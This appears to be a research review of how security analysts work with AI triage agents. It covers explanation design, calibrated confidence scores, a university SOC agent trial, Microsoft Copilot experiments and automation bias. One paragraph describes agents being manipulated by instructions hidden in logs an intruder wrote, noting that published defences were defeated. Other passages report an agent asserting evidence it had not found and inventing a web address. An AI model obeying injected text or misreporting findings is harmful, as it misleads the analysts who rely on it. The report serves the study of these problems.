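Studies of analysts' views have found that they want reasons they can use. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people in 2025 and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?*, a study of explanations in SOCs. Participants preferred explanations with context to bare results on a dashboard. They were also willing to accept output from a less accurate system if its explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. This is reasonable if analysts check the evidence, but a convincing explanation could also lead them to accept a wrong answer.

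*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four kinds of explanation with 24 participants. Participants found a confidence score alone helpful but insufficient, especially for ambiguous or high-risk alerts. Plain-language reasons were quick to read, though several practitioners hesitated to trust free-flowing text. Participants praised counterfactuals as a way to test the AI's logic against their own, and liked a layered format that let them open more detail when needed. The study is useful for suggesting designs, but it had too few participants to rank them reliably.

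More explanation from an AI teammate is not always better. Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues ran an experiment and a set of design sessions on how much an AI teammate should explain at different levels of independence. Participants in the experiment rated the agent that explained less as more trustworthy and more competent, although people lose track of a system's decisions as it acts more independently and so might be expected to want more explanation. The design sessions suggested that people want explanations when they need to know something for their own work. A SOC should not take the experiment as a reason to hide evidence, because trustworthiness ratings do not measure whether people noticed the agent's mistakes.

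Dotterrer and colleagues, including Hauptman, draw two practical lessons from Hauptman's research. Too much explanation can overload people in high-risk work, and a team is likely to miss or disregard explanations that arrive outside the channels it already uses. If the hospital's analysts discuss incidents in a group chat, the agent should post its reason for disabling an account there. Ndichu and colleagues also found that the main obstacles to using explanations in SOCs included poor integration with existing tools, formats that do not match security concepts, and delays during live investigations.

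Explanations take time to read. Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral researcher, found that AI tools reduce the number of alerts but add the strain of interpreting explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails, according to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*. Even a short explanation can usefully show which data the system considered. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites research in which seeing this information helped people recognise a system's limits and biases. If the hospital's agent lists the login records and the rota but not the leave calendar, the analyst can see at once that it didn't check the calendar.

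### What must a confidence score mean?

A score of 15% next to an alert looks like a reason to ignore it. Whether it is depends on the cost of being wrong, which Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, argue that most displays leave out. They suppose that missing an attack costs ten times as much as investigating a false alarm. By the same reasoning that gave the hospital its thresholds for isolating machines, an analyst should investigate whenever the probability of an attack is at least

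1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9.1%

At these costs, the alert with a score of 15% is worth checking. Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore want the display to show a calibrated probability, a warning when the system is uncertain, and a recommendation based on the threshold.

They tested the idea with two standard detectors on UNSW-NB15, a public set of network records. The table shows the results for three rules for deciding which alerts to investigate, with a penalty of 10 for each missed attack and 1 for each false alarm.

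| Detector | Investigate if | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score is at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score is at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated score is at least 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score is at least 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
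| Random forest | Raw score is at least 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated score is at least 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The last rule reduces the cost by more than 80% for both detectors, but no analyst took part. The 70% rule represents people who trust raw scores too much, but Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that such people would behave this way. They have designed a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but have left it for future work. The simulation mostly shows that a system misses fewer attacks if it investigates far more alerts. It cannot separate the benefit of calibration from that of the lower threshold, since both changed together. The uncertainty warning made no difference because it tells the analyst to investigate alerts with scores between 45% and 55%, which the 9.1% threshold had already selected.

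The benchmark also hides how misleading a detector's scores could be in a real SOC. More than half of the records in its standard test set are attacks, whereas fewer than one alert in a hundred may be real in a SOC. Suppose a detector's scores are well calibrated on data in which half the records are attacks, and it gives an alert a 90% probability of being an attack. The evidence has multiplied the odds of an attack by 9, from 1:1 to 9:1. On a network where only one alert in a hundred is real, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, which is a probability of about 8%. The display would still show 90%, although the alert falls below the 9.1% threshold.

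A useful score has to be the probability that this alert is a real intrusion on this network, checked against recent cases there. The analyst also needs to see the threshold for the action she is considering and whether the system has handled similar cases before. Chowdhury and Tanvir treat scores near 50% as uncertain, so their warning would miss an unfamiliar attack that scored 2%. The rejector that Tariq and colleagues designed could warn her about such an attack.

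### Can a person work safely with a partner she does not understand?

Soldiers have long worked with dogs whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people could work with opaque AI systems in much the same way, as handlers instead of users. His examples come from war, where there may be little time to read an explanation.

Wood observes that people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. Trust has several parts, and an opaque system can earn at least some of them. If it passes enough varied tests, people can reasonably regard it as capable and reliable. Wood argues that day-to-day trust then comes mainly from familiarity rather than transparency. A pet's owner may notice that something is wrong before an animal psychologist would, and a tank commander may sense a fault without being able to name it.

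To build this familiarity, Wood wants handlers to be present while the system is in training, to see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. He also wants them to decide when it is safe to deploy, help investigate failures afterwards, and have a say in any retraining. Buying a finished product would not be enough, just as a stranger cannot buy a trained dog and expect it to obey. Wood argues that involving handlers in this way also makes it clear who is responsible for the system's mistakes.

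Dotterrer and colleagues think operators must be able to understand why a defence agent acted in order to judge whether to intervene. Wood accepts that explanations can help a handler who already knows the system well, but fears that they can also give her a false sense of security and dull her instincts. He only sketches this argument, without an experiment, and says that only research on actual teams can settle how useful explanations are.

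His argument depends on the partner staying roughly the same from day to day. Suppose the hospital's analysts have learned that their agent overreacts to foreign addresses and is too lenient with maintenance accounts. One night the vendor replaces the underlying model. In the morning the agent has the same name and screen but may make different mistakes. A dog's handler might notice a change in how the animal moves or behaves, but the analysts may see nothing unusual until the agent gets a case wrong. Their experience could even make things worse if they keep correcting for a fault that is gone and overlook a new one.

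An update to an agent's model can make much of the analysts' experience with it obsolete, as a rough calculation shows. If an agent handles n independent cases without a mistake, the analysts can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases in a row without a mistake, or 30 weeks for an agent that proposes ten containment actions a week. If the vendor changes the model every month, the analysts see only about 43 cases between changes, so they can show at best that the error rate is below about 7%. Replaying old cases through the new model would speed this up, but it would not show how the model handles attacks that were not in those cases.

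Wood recognises that machines differ from dogs in other ways. A mistake in one networked system can spread to many others, and bad or deliberately poisoned training data can cause failures with no parallel in animals. Intruders weaken the comparison further, because an agent built on a language model reads logs, emails and file names that an intruder may have written, and it cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers defeated 12 published defences against such manipulation, with success rates above 90% against most or all of them. An agent that has behaved well for a year can therefore act differently the first time it reads a particular line of text, and its handler may have no warning.

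The handler model fits some SOCs better than others. Analysts who run a local model, as in the George Mason and South Florida trial, can decide when to change it and can take part in its training. Most customers of a hosted product can do neither, but they could ask the vendor to announce changes, keep the old version available for a while, and run the new one in shadow mode first. How closely a team needs to watch an agent may also depend on the task. *Adapt and Overcome*, a study of imagined incident-response cases with 103 survey participants and 22 follow-up interviews, concluded that teams could set an agent's independence according to how formal and predictable the work is at each stage. A hospital might let a newly updated agent keep collecting login records but require approval again before it disables an account. Delaying an update, however, gives intruders more time to learn the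 old version's weaknesses.

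## What do analysts do with a machine's advice at work?

An analyst who disagrees with her agent can delete its recommendation, rewrite its report or start again by hand. If one system keeps the agent's draft and another keeps the report she filed, researchers can compare them to see what she did. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, did this for 108 tickets at a large university's SOC.

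### A read-only agent in a university SOC

Two doctoral students took jobs at the SOC as first-tier analysts and worked regular shifts during a study of about 14 months. Most of their colleagues were also students, working 10 to 20 hours a week. The two noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system, pasting them into another and waiting, and only a small part judging whether an alert was a real intrusion. They therefore built an agent that gathers the evidence and drafts the report but leaves the judgment to the analyst. Xinming Ou, who helped propose the apprentice agent described earlier, also worked on this study.

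The analyst gives the agent a ticket number. The agent reads the ticket, checks the outside address against reputation services (databases of addresses and files that others have reported as malicious), searches the logs for the internal machine involved, and looks up who owns it. Each query depends on the previous answer. The agent then writes a report in the SOC's usual format, with a verdict, the evidence and a recommendation. Its language model runs on a computer inside the SOC, and every tool it can call is read-only, so it can recommend isolating a machine but can't isolate one itself.

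The researchers first used the agent on their own tickets. From late April 2026 they offered it to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, and told them to treat its output as support for their own decisions. Using it was optional. By the end of July, six analysts had run 108 tickets through it, 100 of them run by just three analysts.

### What analysts kept and what they struck out

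Analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). They tended to keep either nearly all of a draft or very little of it. The filed report was at least 95% similar to the draft on 59 tickets, and the analyst wrote the report from scratch on 10. On 20 tickets, the analyst kept the draft essentially whole and changed only the recommendation. At least half of these 20 were among the 59.

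The table sorts the tickets by the agent's verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Recommended action struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

The analyst's verdict differed from the agent's on 36 tickets, and in all but two of these cases the analyst chose the less serious verdict. Analysts' changes to the recommendations show the same tendency. Benign drafts recommended no action, so analysts had nothing to remove. On the other 70 tickets, analysts kept the recommendation 36 times and removed it 34 times, which is much less agreement than the overall 69% suggests. They never added a stronger action than the agent had proposed. In two cases they removed an action only because it had already happened.

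These analysts restrained an agent that raised too many alarms. We don't know whether they would also have caught an agent that missed intrusions. They accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts, but the verdicts they filed don't show whether they checked any of them. Even if an independent reviewer had confirmed all 38, the true error rate on such verdicts could be as high as about 8% (3/38, by the rule of thumb used earlier for updates).

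On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. Those verdicts may well have been right, but anyone who reads the tickets later, including an agent that learns from them, will find a confident conclusion and no sign of the first agent's doubt.

### Tunnels, blocked traffic and one clear mistake

Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one rule, which looks for the default web addresses of Cloudflare tunnels. A tunnel makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. Some intruders use tunnels to control machines they have broken into, so each alert looks suspicious by itself. But university students run their own devices, and setting up a tunnel is normal for them. The analysts knew this, but the agent could not have found it in any system it searched.

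Banstola and colleagues conclude that the agent's problem was a missing base rate rather than bad reasoning. Analysts could edit the agent's instructions, so they could have told it about the students. But assuming that a tunnel on that campus belongs to a student would help an intruder who used one, whether an analyst or the agent made the assumption.

On seven tickets, the agent classified the activity as malicious and the analyst classified it as benign. The researchers counted only one of these as a clear mistake by the agent. In that case, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless service that tells visitors their own internet address. The alert included a background link to a page about a data-stealing program that uses such services. The agent reported that program as if it were on the machine, although it had written in its own draft that a search there found no matching activity.

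The other six could reasonably have been labelled either way. Five of them depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation against a match with a known attack pattern. In four of those five, the traffic had come from a large cloud provider and the firewall had already blocked it. The agent judged the traffic malicious because of the pattern, and the analysts closed the tickets as benign because the traffic had been stopped. They may have agreed on the facts, since "malicious" can describe what a sender intended and "benign" can mean that no harm was done. A SOC that wants to measure how often its analysts agree with a machine should first decide how to label failed attacks, which were common in the Illinois records too.

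Since the people who built the agent also classified these disagreements, an outsider might have counted more errors.

### Why screenshots mattered

The first version of the agent reported its lookup results as text. Analysts at this SOC always attached screenshots of each source to their own reports and were unwilling to accept the agent's text even when it was correct. One insisted on repeating the lookups by hand, which defeated the purpose of having the agent.

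From 28 May, whenever the agent looked something up, it also opened the corresponding page in a browser and attached a screenshot. The investigation stayed the same. Analysts ran three tickets through the agent in the four weeks before the change and 105 in the nine weeks after it. The median similarity between the agent's draft and the filed report rose from 50%, which is typical of a report written from scratch, to 96.7%. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 tickets.

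Banstola and colleagues attribute the change to verifiability, or how easily an analyst can check a claim without redoing the work. A language model can write that a reputation service flagged an address when no such result exists. On one of the tunnel tickets, the agent similarly named a specific web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. A screenshot is harder to doubt because the browser takes it from the original page, and this model could produce only text, so it could not have made the image itself. The analyst can also show the screenshot to whoever reviews her report.

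The screenshots made individual facts easy to check. For these analysts, that seems to have been enough to make the agent worth using, even though the model's reasoning was no less opaque.

Three tickets are too few for a reliable comparison, though, and other things changed as well. Analysts were getting used to the agent, and many wrote their own instructions for it, specifying the order of the investigation and the layout of the report. The median similarity was 98% under these personal instructions and 70% under the original ones, partly because the drafts looked more like what the analyst would have written. An agent that follows an analyst's routine may also miss the same things the analyst would.

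The malware mistake also shows that a screenshot is more useful for checking whether a fact is true than whether it is relevant. The agent had looked up the malware on a reputation site, so a screenshot of that page would have been genuine but would have contained no information about the Windows machine.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a case of the same difficulty from an earlier stage of the project. An alert warned of a possible attack on a database through one of the university's web servers. The agent relied on the alert's description and the sender's bad reputation, judged the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. One of the researchers then told it to read the traffic itself. The suspicious text was part of the name of an image file, "Reverse(1)", and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false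 alarm. Its mistake was not checking the traffic, so every fact in its first report could still have been correct.

### Did the agent save time?

Of the three main users, the first closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, having estimated before the trial that a ticket took 10 to 20 minutes by hand. The second had a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimate of about 15. The third had a median of 20.6 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so that analyst may have saved or lost time, depending on the tickets. Banstola and colleagues used these times and follow-up interviews to estimate a time saving of 30% to 50%.

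Nobody timed the analysts working without the agent, so the comparison depends on their estimates. The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was. But analysts chose which tickets to give it and may have picked the ones it handled quickly.

In the earlier trial, the two researchers timed themselves working through eight tickets once by hand and once with the agent, alternating which came first. The times listed by Banstola and colleagues add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving of about 36%, although they describe it as roughly 40%. The agent saved 56% of the time on tickets the researchers had already solved by hand, but only 4% on tickets where they used the agent first. Alternating the order should cancel out some of the effect of order. Still, a trial of eight tickets handled by the people who built the tool can show only that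 a saving is plausible.

### How analysts used AI in other workplaces

Analysts in the SOC at the security company eSentire had a much simpler tool, GPT-4, and used it differently. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked it over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. About 31% of the questions concerned computer commands, typically what a given command does. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

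Martin Lochner, one of the researchers, said in a news release from CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, that analysts preferred evidence and context to direct answers. The logs are consistent with this, but also with the simpler explanation that GPT-4 often lacked the facts to give a verdict, because it had no access to eSentire's systems and company rules kept analysts from giving it confidential data. Its explanations of commands also tended to point out suspicious behaviour, so an analyst who asked only what a command did might still receive something close to a verdict.

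The university's agent included a verdict in every draft, and analysts kept two-thirds of those verdicts. People who seldom ask a machine for its conclusion may still adopt one presented alongside the evidence. A SOC that wants its analysts to reach their own view first could have the agent withhold its verdict until they have recorded theirs.

Some analysts at eSentire used the tool much more than others. One sent about 600 of the questions, while 34 of the 45 used it only lightly. Of the 13 light users who stopped within two months, most showed no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. Two longer-term users kept using it despite apparent errors. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or whether they led to faster or better decisions. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data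 and analysts' accounts of their experience.

Neither of these tools could act, so neither study could show how much power analysts would give a machine that can. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*. They analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Most people who described using the tools in investigations treated them as advisers or let them propose actions for a person to approve. Some let the software close routine, low-impact alerts and pass anything unusual to a person. Only five posts described handing over whole classes of routine work, including one from a self-described security chief whose system isolated machines and disabled accounts by itself.

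Posts that judged the tools' efficiency were mostly positive (54 of 64), but those that judged their reliability (55 of 58) or their ability to work without supervision (41 of 47) were mostly negative. One person wrote that triage time had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than 2. Another complained that correcting the tool took nearly four times as much effort as dealing with incidents. Nath and colleagues could not verify the writers' identities or figures, and they caution that Reddit users may be more interested in new technology than most practitioners.

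Interviews avoid some of these problems, because the researcher knows who is speaking. For *The Impact of Emerging AI Practices on the Cybersecurity Workforce* (2026), Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed 28 security professionals from 26 organisations. According to a summary by Banstola and colleagues, the professionals used language models a good deal but worried about reliability, the work of checking the output, leaks of sensitive data and a lack of guidance from their employers.

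Checking AI output can cause stress as well as delay. In a survey covered by ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools*, nearly half of security professionals said AI had reduced their stress at work, but 32% said AI had increased it. The more stressed respondents were more likely to spend a long time deciding when to trust the output. Half of all respondents said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable when an action AI recommended goes wrong, which gives analysts a strong reason to want evidence they can attach to a report.

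*Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a 2026 workshop paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes fieldwork in which two graduate students spent six months in a large company's SOC and built tools with its staff. One tool helped analysts write search queries in the security vendor's query language. The vendor offered a similar assistant, but it did not have access to some of the company's data. The students' version drew on documents in which they and the analysts set out the steps of an investigation and the queries that went with them. Analysts were willing to share this knowledge in conversation but were slow to write it down until the SOC's director required it.

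A month after the students had left, two of the three analysts they asked said that the tools were still in use. One said they used them when they needed to. This is modest evidence of lasting value, since all three had helped to design the tools. One analyst also mentioned having to wait for employees to confirm whether suspicious activity was theirs, a delay that better drafting cannot remove. With richer data from the queries, analysts had to ask less often, but the hospital's night analyst would still have to telephone the radiographer.

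### What willing users cannot show

In nearly all of these accounts a person makes the final decision, and most practitioners seem to want it that way. The workplace studies are weaker evidence of this preference than they appear, because the tools gave analysts little choice. The university's agent could not close a ticket, and GPT-4 at eSentire could neither open nor close one. The Reddit posts are more informative because they discussed products that can act alone, and most of the writers still objected.

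Analysts can also have the final decision without reaching it independently. Banstola and colleagues think their results ease the worry that analysts will trust AI too much, because analysts changed verdicts, struck out actions and caught an invented web address. These corrections show that analysts read the drafts critically at least some of the time, but not how often they accepted a wrong one, because nobody investigated the tickets again without the agent's help. Measuring that requires cases whose right answer is known in advance, as in controlled tests of accuracy and automation bias.

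The conditions at the university also favoured caution. Managers had picked experienced analysts, who decided for themselves when to use the agent, and researchers were there to answer questions. The agent had no official approval, so analysts used it at their own risk. If a company approved such an agent and expected everyone to close more tickets with it, analysts would have less time to check its advice and more reason to assume that somebody else had checked it. Habits may change even without that pressure. By the last two weeks of the study, one of the main users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

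New analysts may be the most affected. The experienced analysts could settle the tunnel alerts because they had already learned what was normal on their network. Nath and colleagues point out that supervising AI takes expertise that analysts have traditionally gained from the routine work AI is now taking over. An analyst who starts her career by approving drafts might never learn that students set up tunnels, or how to recognize an intruder's.

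## Do mixed teams decide better than people or machines alone?

To test whether an analyst and an agent decide better together, researchers have to give cases with known answers to analysts alone, the agent alone, and both together. Few security studies have tested all three, but studies in other fields often have. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers.

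On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro and colleagues express each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, to compare tests with different scales. The gain over people alone was 0.64, which is fairly large. The table compares people working with AI to the better of the two alone.

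| Experiments | Gain or loss (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19, possibly by chance |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Triage means choosing among fixed options, while writing an incident report is closer to creating content. The AI systems in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, so the overall average matters less than the last two rows. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an analyst does when actions need approval first. If the pattern holds, more tasks will move into the last row as AI improves, and there the person's involvement lowers the score.

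### Knowing whose answer to trust

Suppose an analyst and an agent each judge the same 100 alerts as harmless or malicious. The analyst judges 80 correctly and the agent 85. If the analyst is also wrong about all 15 alerts that the agent misjudges, no way of combining their answers can score above 85, because neither has the right answer for those 15.

If their mistakes are independent, both are right about 68 alerts and both are wrong about 3. They disagree about the remaining 29, where the agent is right 17 times and the analyst 12 times. Suppose the analyst makes the final choice and picks the right answer in a share q of these disagreements. The team then gets this many alerts right:

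68 + 29q

If the analyst chose correctly in every disagreement, the team would reach 97. If her choices were no better than chance, it would get 82.5, which is better than the analyst alone but worse than the agent alone, as in the average experiment. To beat the agent, she has to choose correctly in more than 17 of the 29 disagreements, or about 59%.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task but not on another. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. If people and the AI made mistakes on the reviews independently, people chose the right answer in about 60%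 of disagreements but needed about 69% to match the AI's accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

An AI partner that reasons like a person may therefore be less useful than it sounds. Cleotilde Gonzalez's research group studies how people defend simulated networks, using games such as the one in Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023), *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*. In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024), a computer model of human learning made decisions similar to those of human players against two automated attackers. The experiment did not test people and the model working together. An analyst might find such a partner easy to follow, but it would probably make many of the same mistakes she does, so its agreement would be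 weak evidence that she was right.

### Microsoft's trials of its assistants

Much of the experimental evidence in security comes from Microsoft, which tested its own products. In its first trials, participants analysed a simulated ransomware attack and an email fraud (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*). Later trials covered failed logins and misconfigured devices (Bono and Xu, 2024, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*) and an agent that helps administrators set the rules for who may log in to what (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*). In each trial, only some participants had the AI. The time savings reported are for reaching the same accuracy.

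| Participants | Accuracy with the AI | Time with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 147 security professionals | 7% higher | 23% less |
| 149 security novices | 35% higher | 26% less |
| 181 IT administrators | 35% higher | 30% less |
| 162 identity administrators | 48% higher | 43% less |

These are large gains, and the trials can show that the AI helped people. But the trials had no group in which the AI worked alone, so they can't show that the mixed teams did better than the AI would have by itself.

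The measures also favour the assistant. In the first trials, participants wrote incident summaries, and an AI grader counted how many of 15 key facts each one contained. Professionals with Copilot included an average of 6.95, compared with 4.67 for those without it. But Edelman and colleagues did not ask the grader to look for unsupported claims, so an invented detail would not have lowered a summary's score. They also acknowledge that their tasks matched Copilot's abilities more closely than real work would.

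Professionals took 26% longer with Copilot on one task, choosing a response, perhaps because the tool often took more than 20 seconds to open. Novices thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it finished only 5 minutes later. The true saving is hard to know because many in the group without Copilot gave up on questions. Still, the gap between the two figures is a reason for caution about any study that relies on analysts' own estimates of time saved, including the one at the university SOC.

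Copilot helped the IT administrators most when they had to write an answer. They reported 146% more relevant facts with it, while their gain on multiple-choice questions was 12% and could have been due to chance. This fits the meta-analysis, in which AI was more useful for creating content than for choosing among options. A quarter of the administrators without Copilot used another AI tool, mostly ChatGPT, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of having AI over having none.

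### Would the phishing agent have done better alone?

A later Microsoft trial contains enough detail to compare all the arrangements. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as phishing, meaning fake messages that try to steal a password or get someone to open a malicious file. One group worked without the AI agent. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. A third saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had set it.

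The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the original sample, so Bono changed some of its verdicts to see how analysts respond to bad advice. Every queue contained one harmless email marked malicious and one phishing email marked safe, with a plausible reason. With these changes, the agent appeared to catch four of the five phishing emails in each queue and raise one false alarm, which Bono says is close to its accuracy on large samples.

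The next table applies the error rates he reports to one such queue. The points follow the trial's scoring, in which analysts earned four points for each phishing email they caught and one for each harmless email they recognised.

| Who decides | Phishing caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 20) | Points (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst without the agent | 4.1 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
| Analyst reviews every email and sees the agent's verdicts | 4.1 | 3.2 | 33.0 |
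| Analyst reviews only the emails the agent calls malicious | 3.5 | 0.5 | 33.5 |
| Agent alone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 35.0 |

Both kinds of mixed team did better than the analyst alone and slightly worse than the agent alone. The differences among the last three rows are small and may be due to chance, but their order is consistent with the meta-analysis. In the original sample, the agent was always right, so analysts could only make the results worse by overruling it. They rejected 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts.

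Bono compares the mixed team with analysts working alone. On the original sample, analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent flagged as malicious found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. If 20% of emails were phishing and the agent made the errors described above, they would still find 3.1 times as many. Comparison with the third group shows that, in both cases, about 83% of the improvement came from dividing the work, which left analysts fewer harmless emails to read, and only 17% came from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

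### Other security experiments

In one small experiment, people working with a tool classified network alerts more accurately than either the people or the tool did alone. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that selects the parts of a network record worth examining and shows the evidence for and against each type of attack, but doesn't recommend an answer. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts in each condition. They were right 65.4% of the time when they saw all the data without help, and 86.5% when they saw only the tool's selection. The tool alone was right 75% of the time.

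When participants could switch between the selection and the full data, the improvement disappeared and their accuracy fell back to 65.4%. Some became unsure when the two views pointed to different answers. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. The experiment involved few people and alerts, and the tool had learned from simulated analysts, so it mainly suggests a design worth testing on professionals. That design may have worked because the machine and the person did different jobs.

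Human-AI teams might also do well at incident summaries, which involve both routine writing and judgement. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, by Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, used 18 analysts and 50 real incidents to test language models both as sole authors of these summaries and as assistants to analysts. Most of the researchers work at Google, which had already claimed in a blog post (Google, 2024) that generative AI let its staff write better summaries 51% faster. Readers of the summaries include auditors and lawyers, who may act on a wrong fact months later, so a trial should measure accuracy as well as the time saved in writing.

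The design of *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) could separate the contributions of person and machine. Eighty online workers each played 40 rounds of a game in which they chose one of six points in a network to defend. Half also saw an AI model's probabilities for the attacker's next move, and two automated defenders played on the same network. However, the participants were paid 3 to 5 dollars and needed no security experience, and a six-point network leaves out most of what makes an analyst's judgement valuable.

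Experiments with real military teams have a different limit, which is that few teams take part. At a NATO exercise in 2022, three of six teams, chosen by lot, received a prototype defence agent while they protected a simulated power grid (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*). Three teams can be picked from six in 20 ways, so even if the teams with the agent had taken the top three places, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20.

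### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Bono measured it directly by altering the agent's verdicts to clear phishing emails. Analysts working without the agent missed 17% of these emails, while those who saw its verdict missed 46%. Both groups had the same emails and evidence, so about three in ten analysts overlooked an attack that they would probably have noticed without the advice.

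Still, it was reasonable for these analysts to follow the agent. Bono had told them that the agent was right about 95% of the emails it called harmless, and following its advice raised their accuracy on harmless emails from 65% to 86%. If the agent called 20 emails harmless and one was an attack, its advice would prevent about four false alarms and cause about 0.29 extra missed attacks. Deferring was therefore better as long as a missed attack did less than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, though a hospital might well judge the harm to be greater than that.

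The evidence only partly supports Bono's conclusion that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict spent 53% more time on malicious emails, which suggests they were still investigating. When the agent wrongly flagged an email as malicious, 54% of them agreed, compared with 48% of analysts who judged such emails malicious without seeing its verdict. But each analyst saw only one such email, and with about 50 analysts per group, only a difference of roughly 19 percentage points or more would have been distinguishable from chance.

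Knowing a little about AI may make people more likely to rely too heavily on its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in an imagined military setting. Participants could change their answer after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn measured people's existing knowledge and did not assign anyone to training, so the result can't show that a short course would cause overreliance. The participants were also members of the public, and no real aircraft were at stake.

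People can also trust a machine too little after they see it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting program make errors became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. In the example of the 100 alerts, an analyst who ignores her agent after one mistake gets 80 answers right instead of a possible 85. The analyst at eSentire who gave up on GPT-4 after two wrong answers may have reacted this way, or may have been right that it didn't suit the work.

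Microsoft's trials tested people only on short sets of tasks, so they would probably miss any loss of skill, which takes longer to appear. The clearest warning comes from a study of experienced doctors in Poland who looked for growths that can turn into bowel cancer (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detector and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

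A similar decline would make an analyst worse at working with the agent, as well as at filling in when it is unavailable. If her accuracy in the example fell from 80% to 70%, she and the agent would disagree about 36 alerts, and the agent would be right in 25.5 of those cases on average. She would then have to choose correctly in 71% of disagreements to improve on the agent, up from 59%, even though her judgement would be less reliable.

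### Six hundred requests in a shift

Suppose three of the hospital's analysts have to approve 600 proposed actions in an eight-hour shift. They have 1,440 working minutes between them:

3 × 8 × 60 / 600 = 2.4 minutes per request

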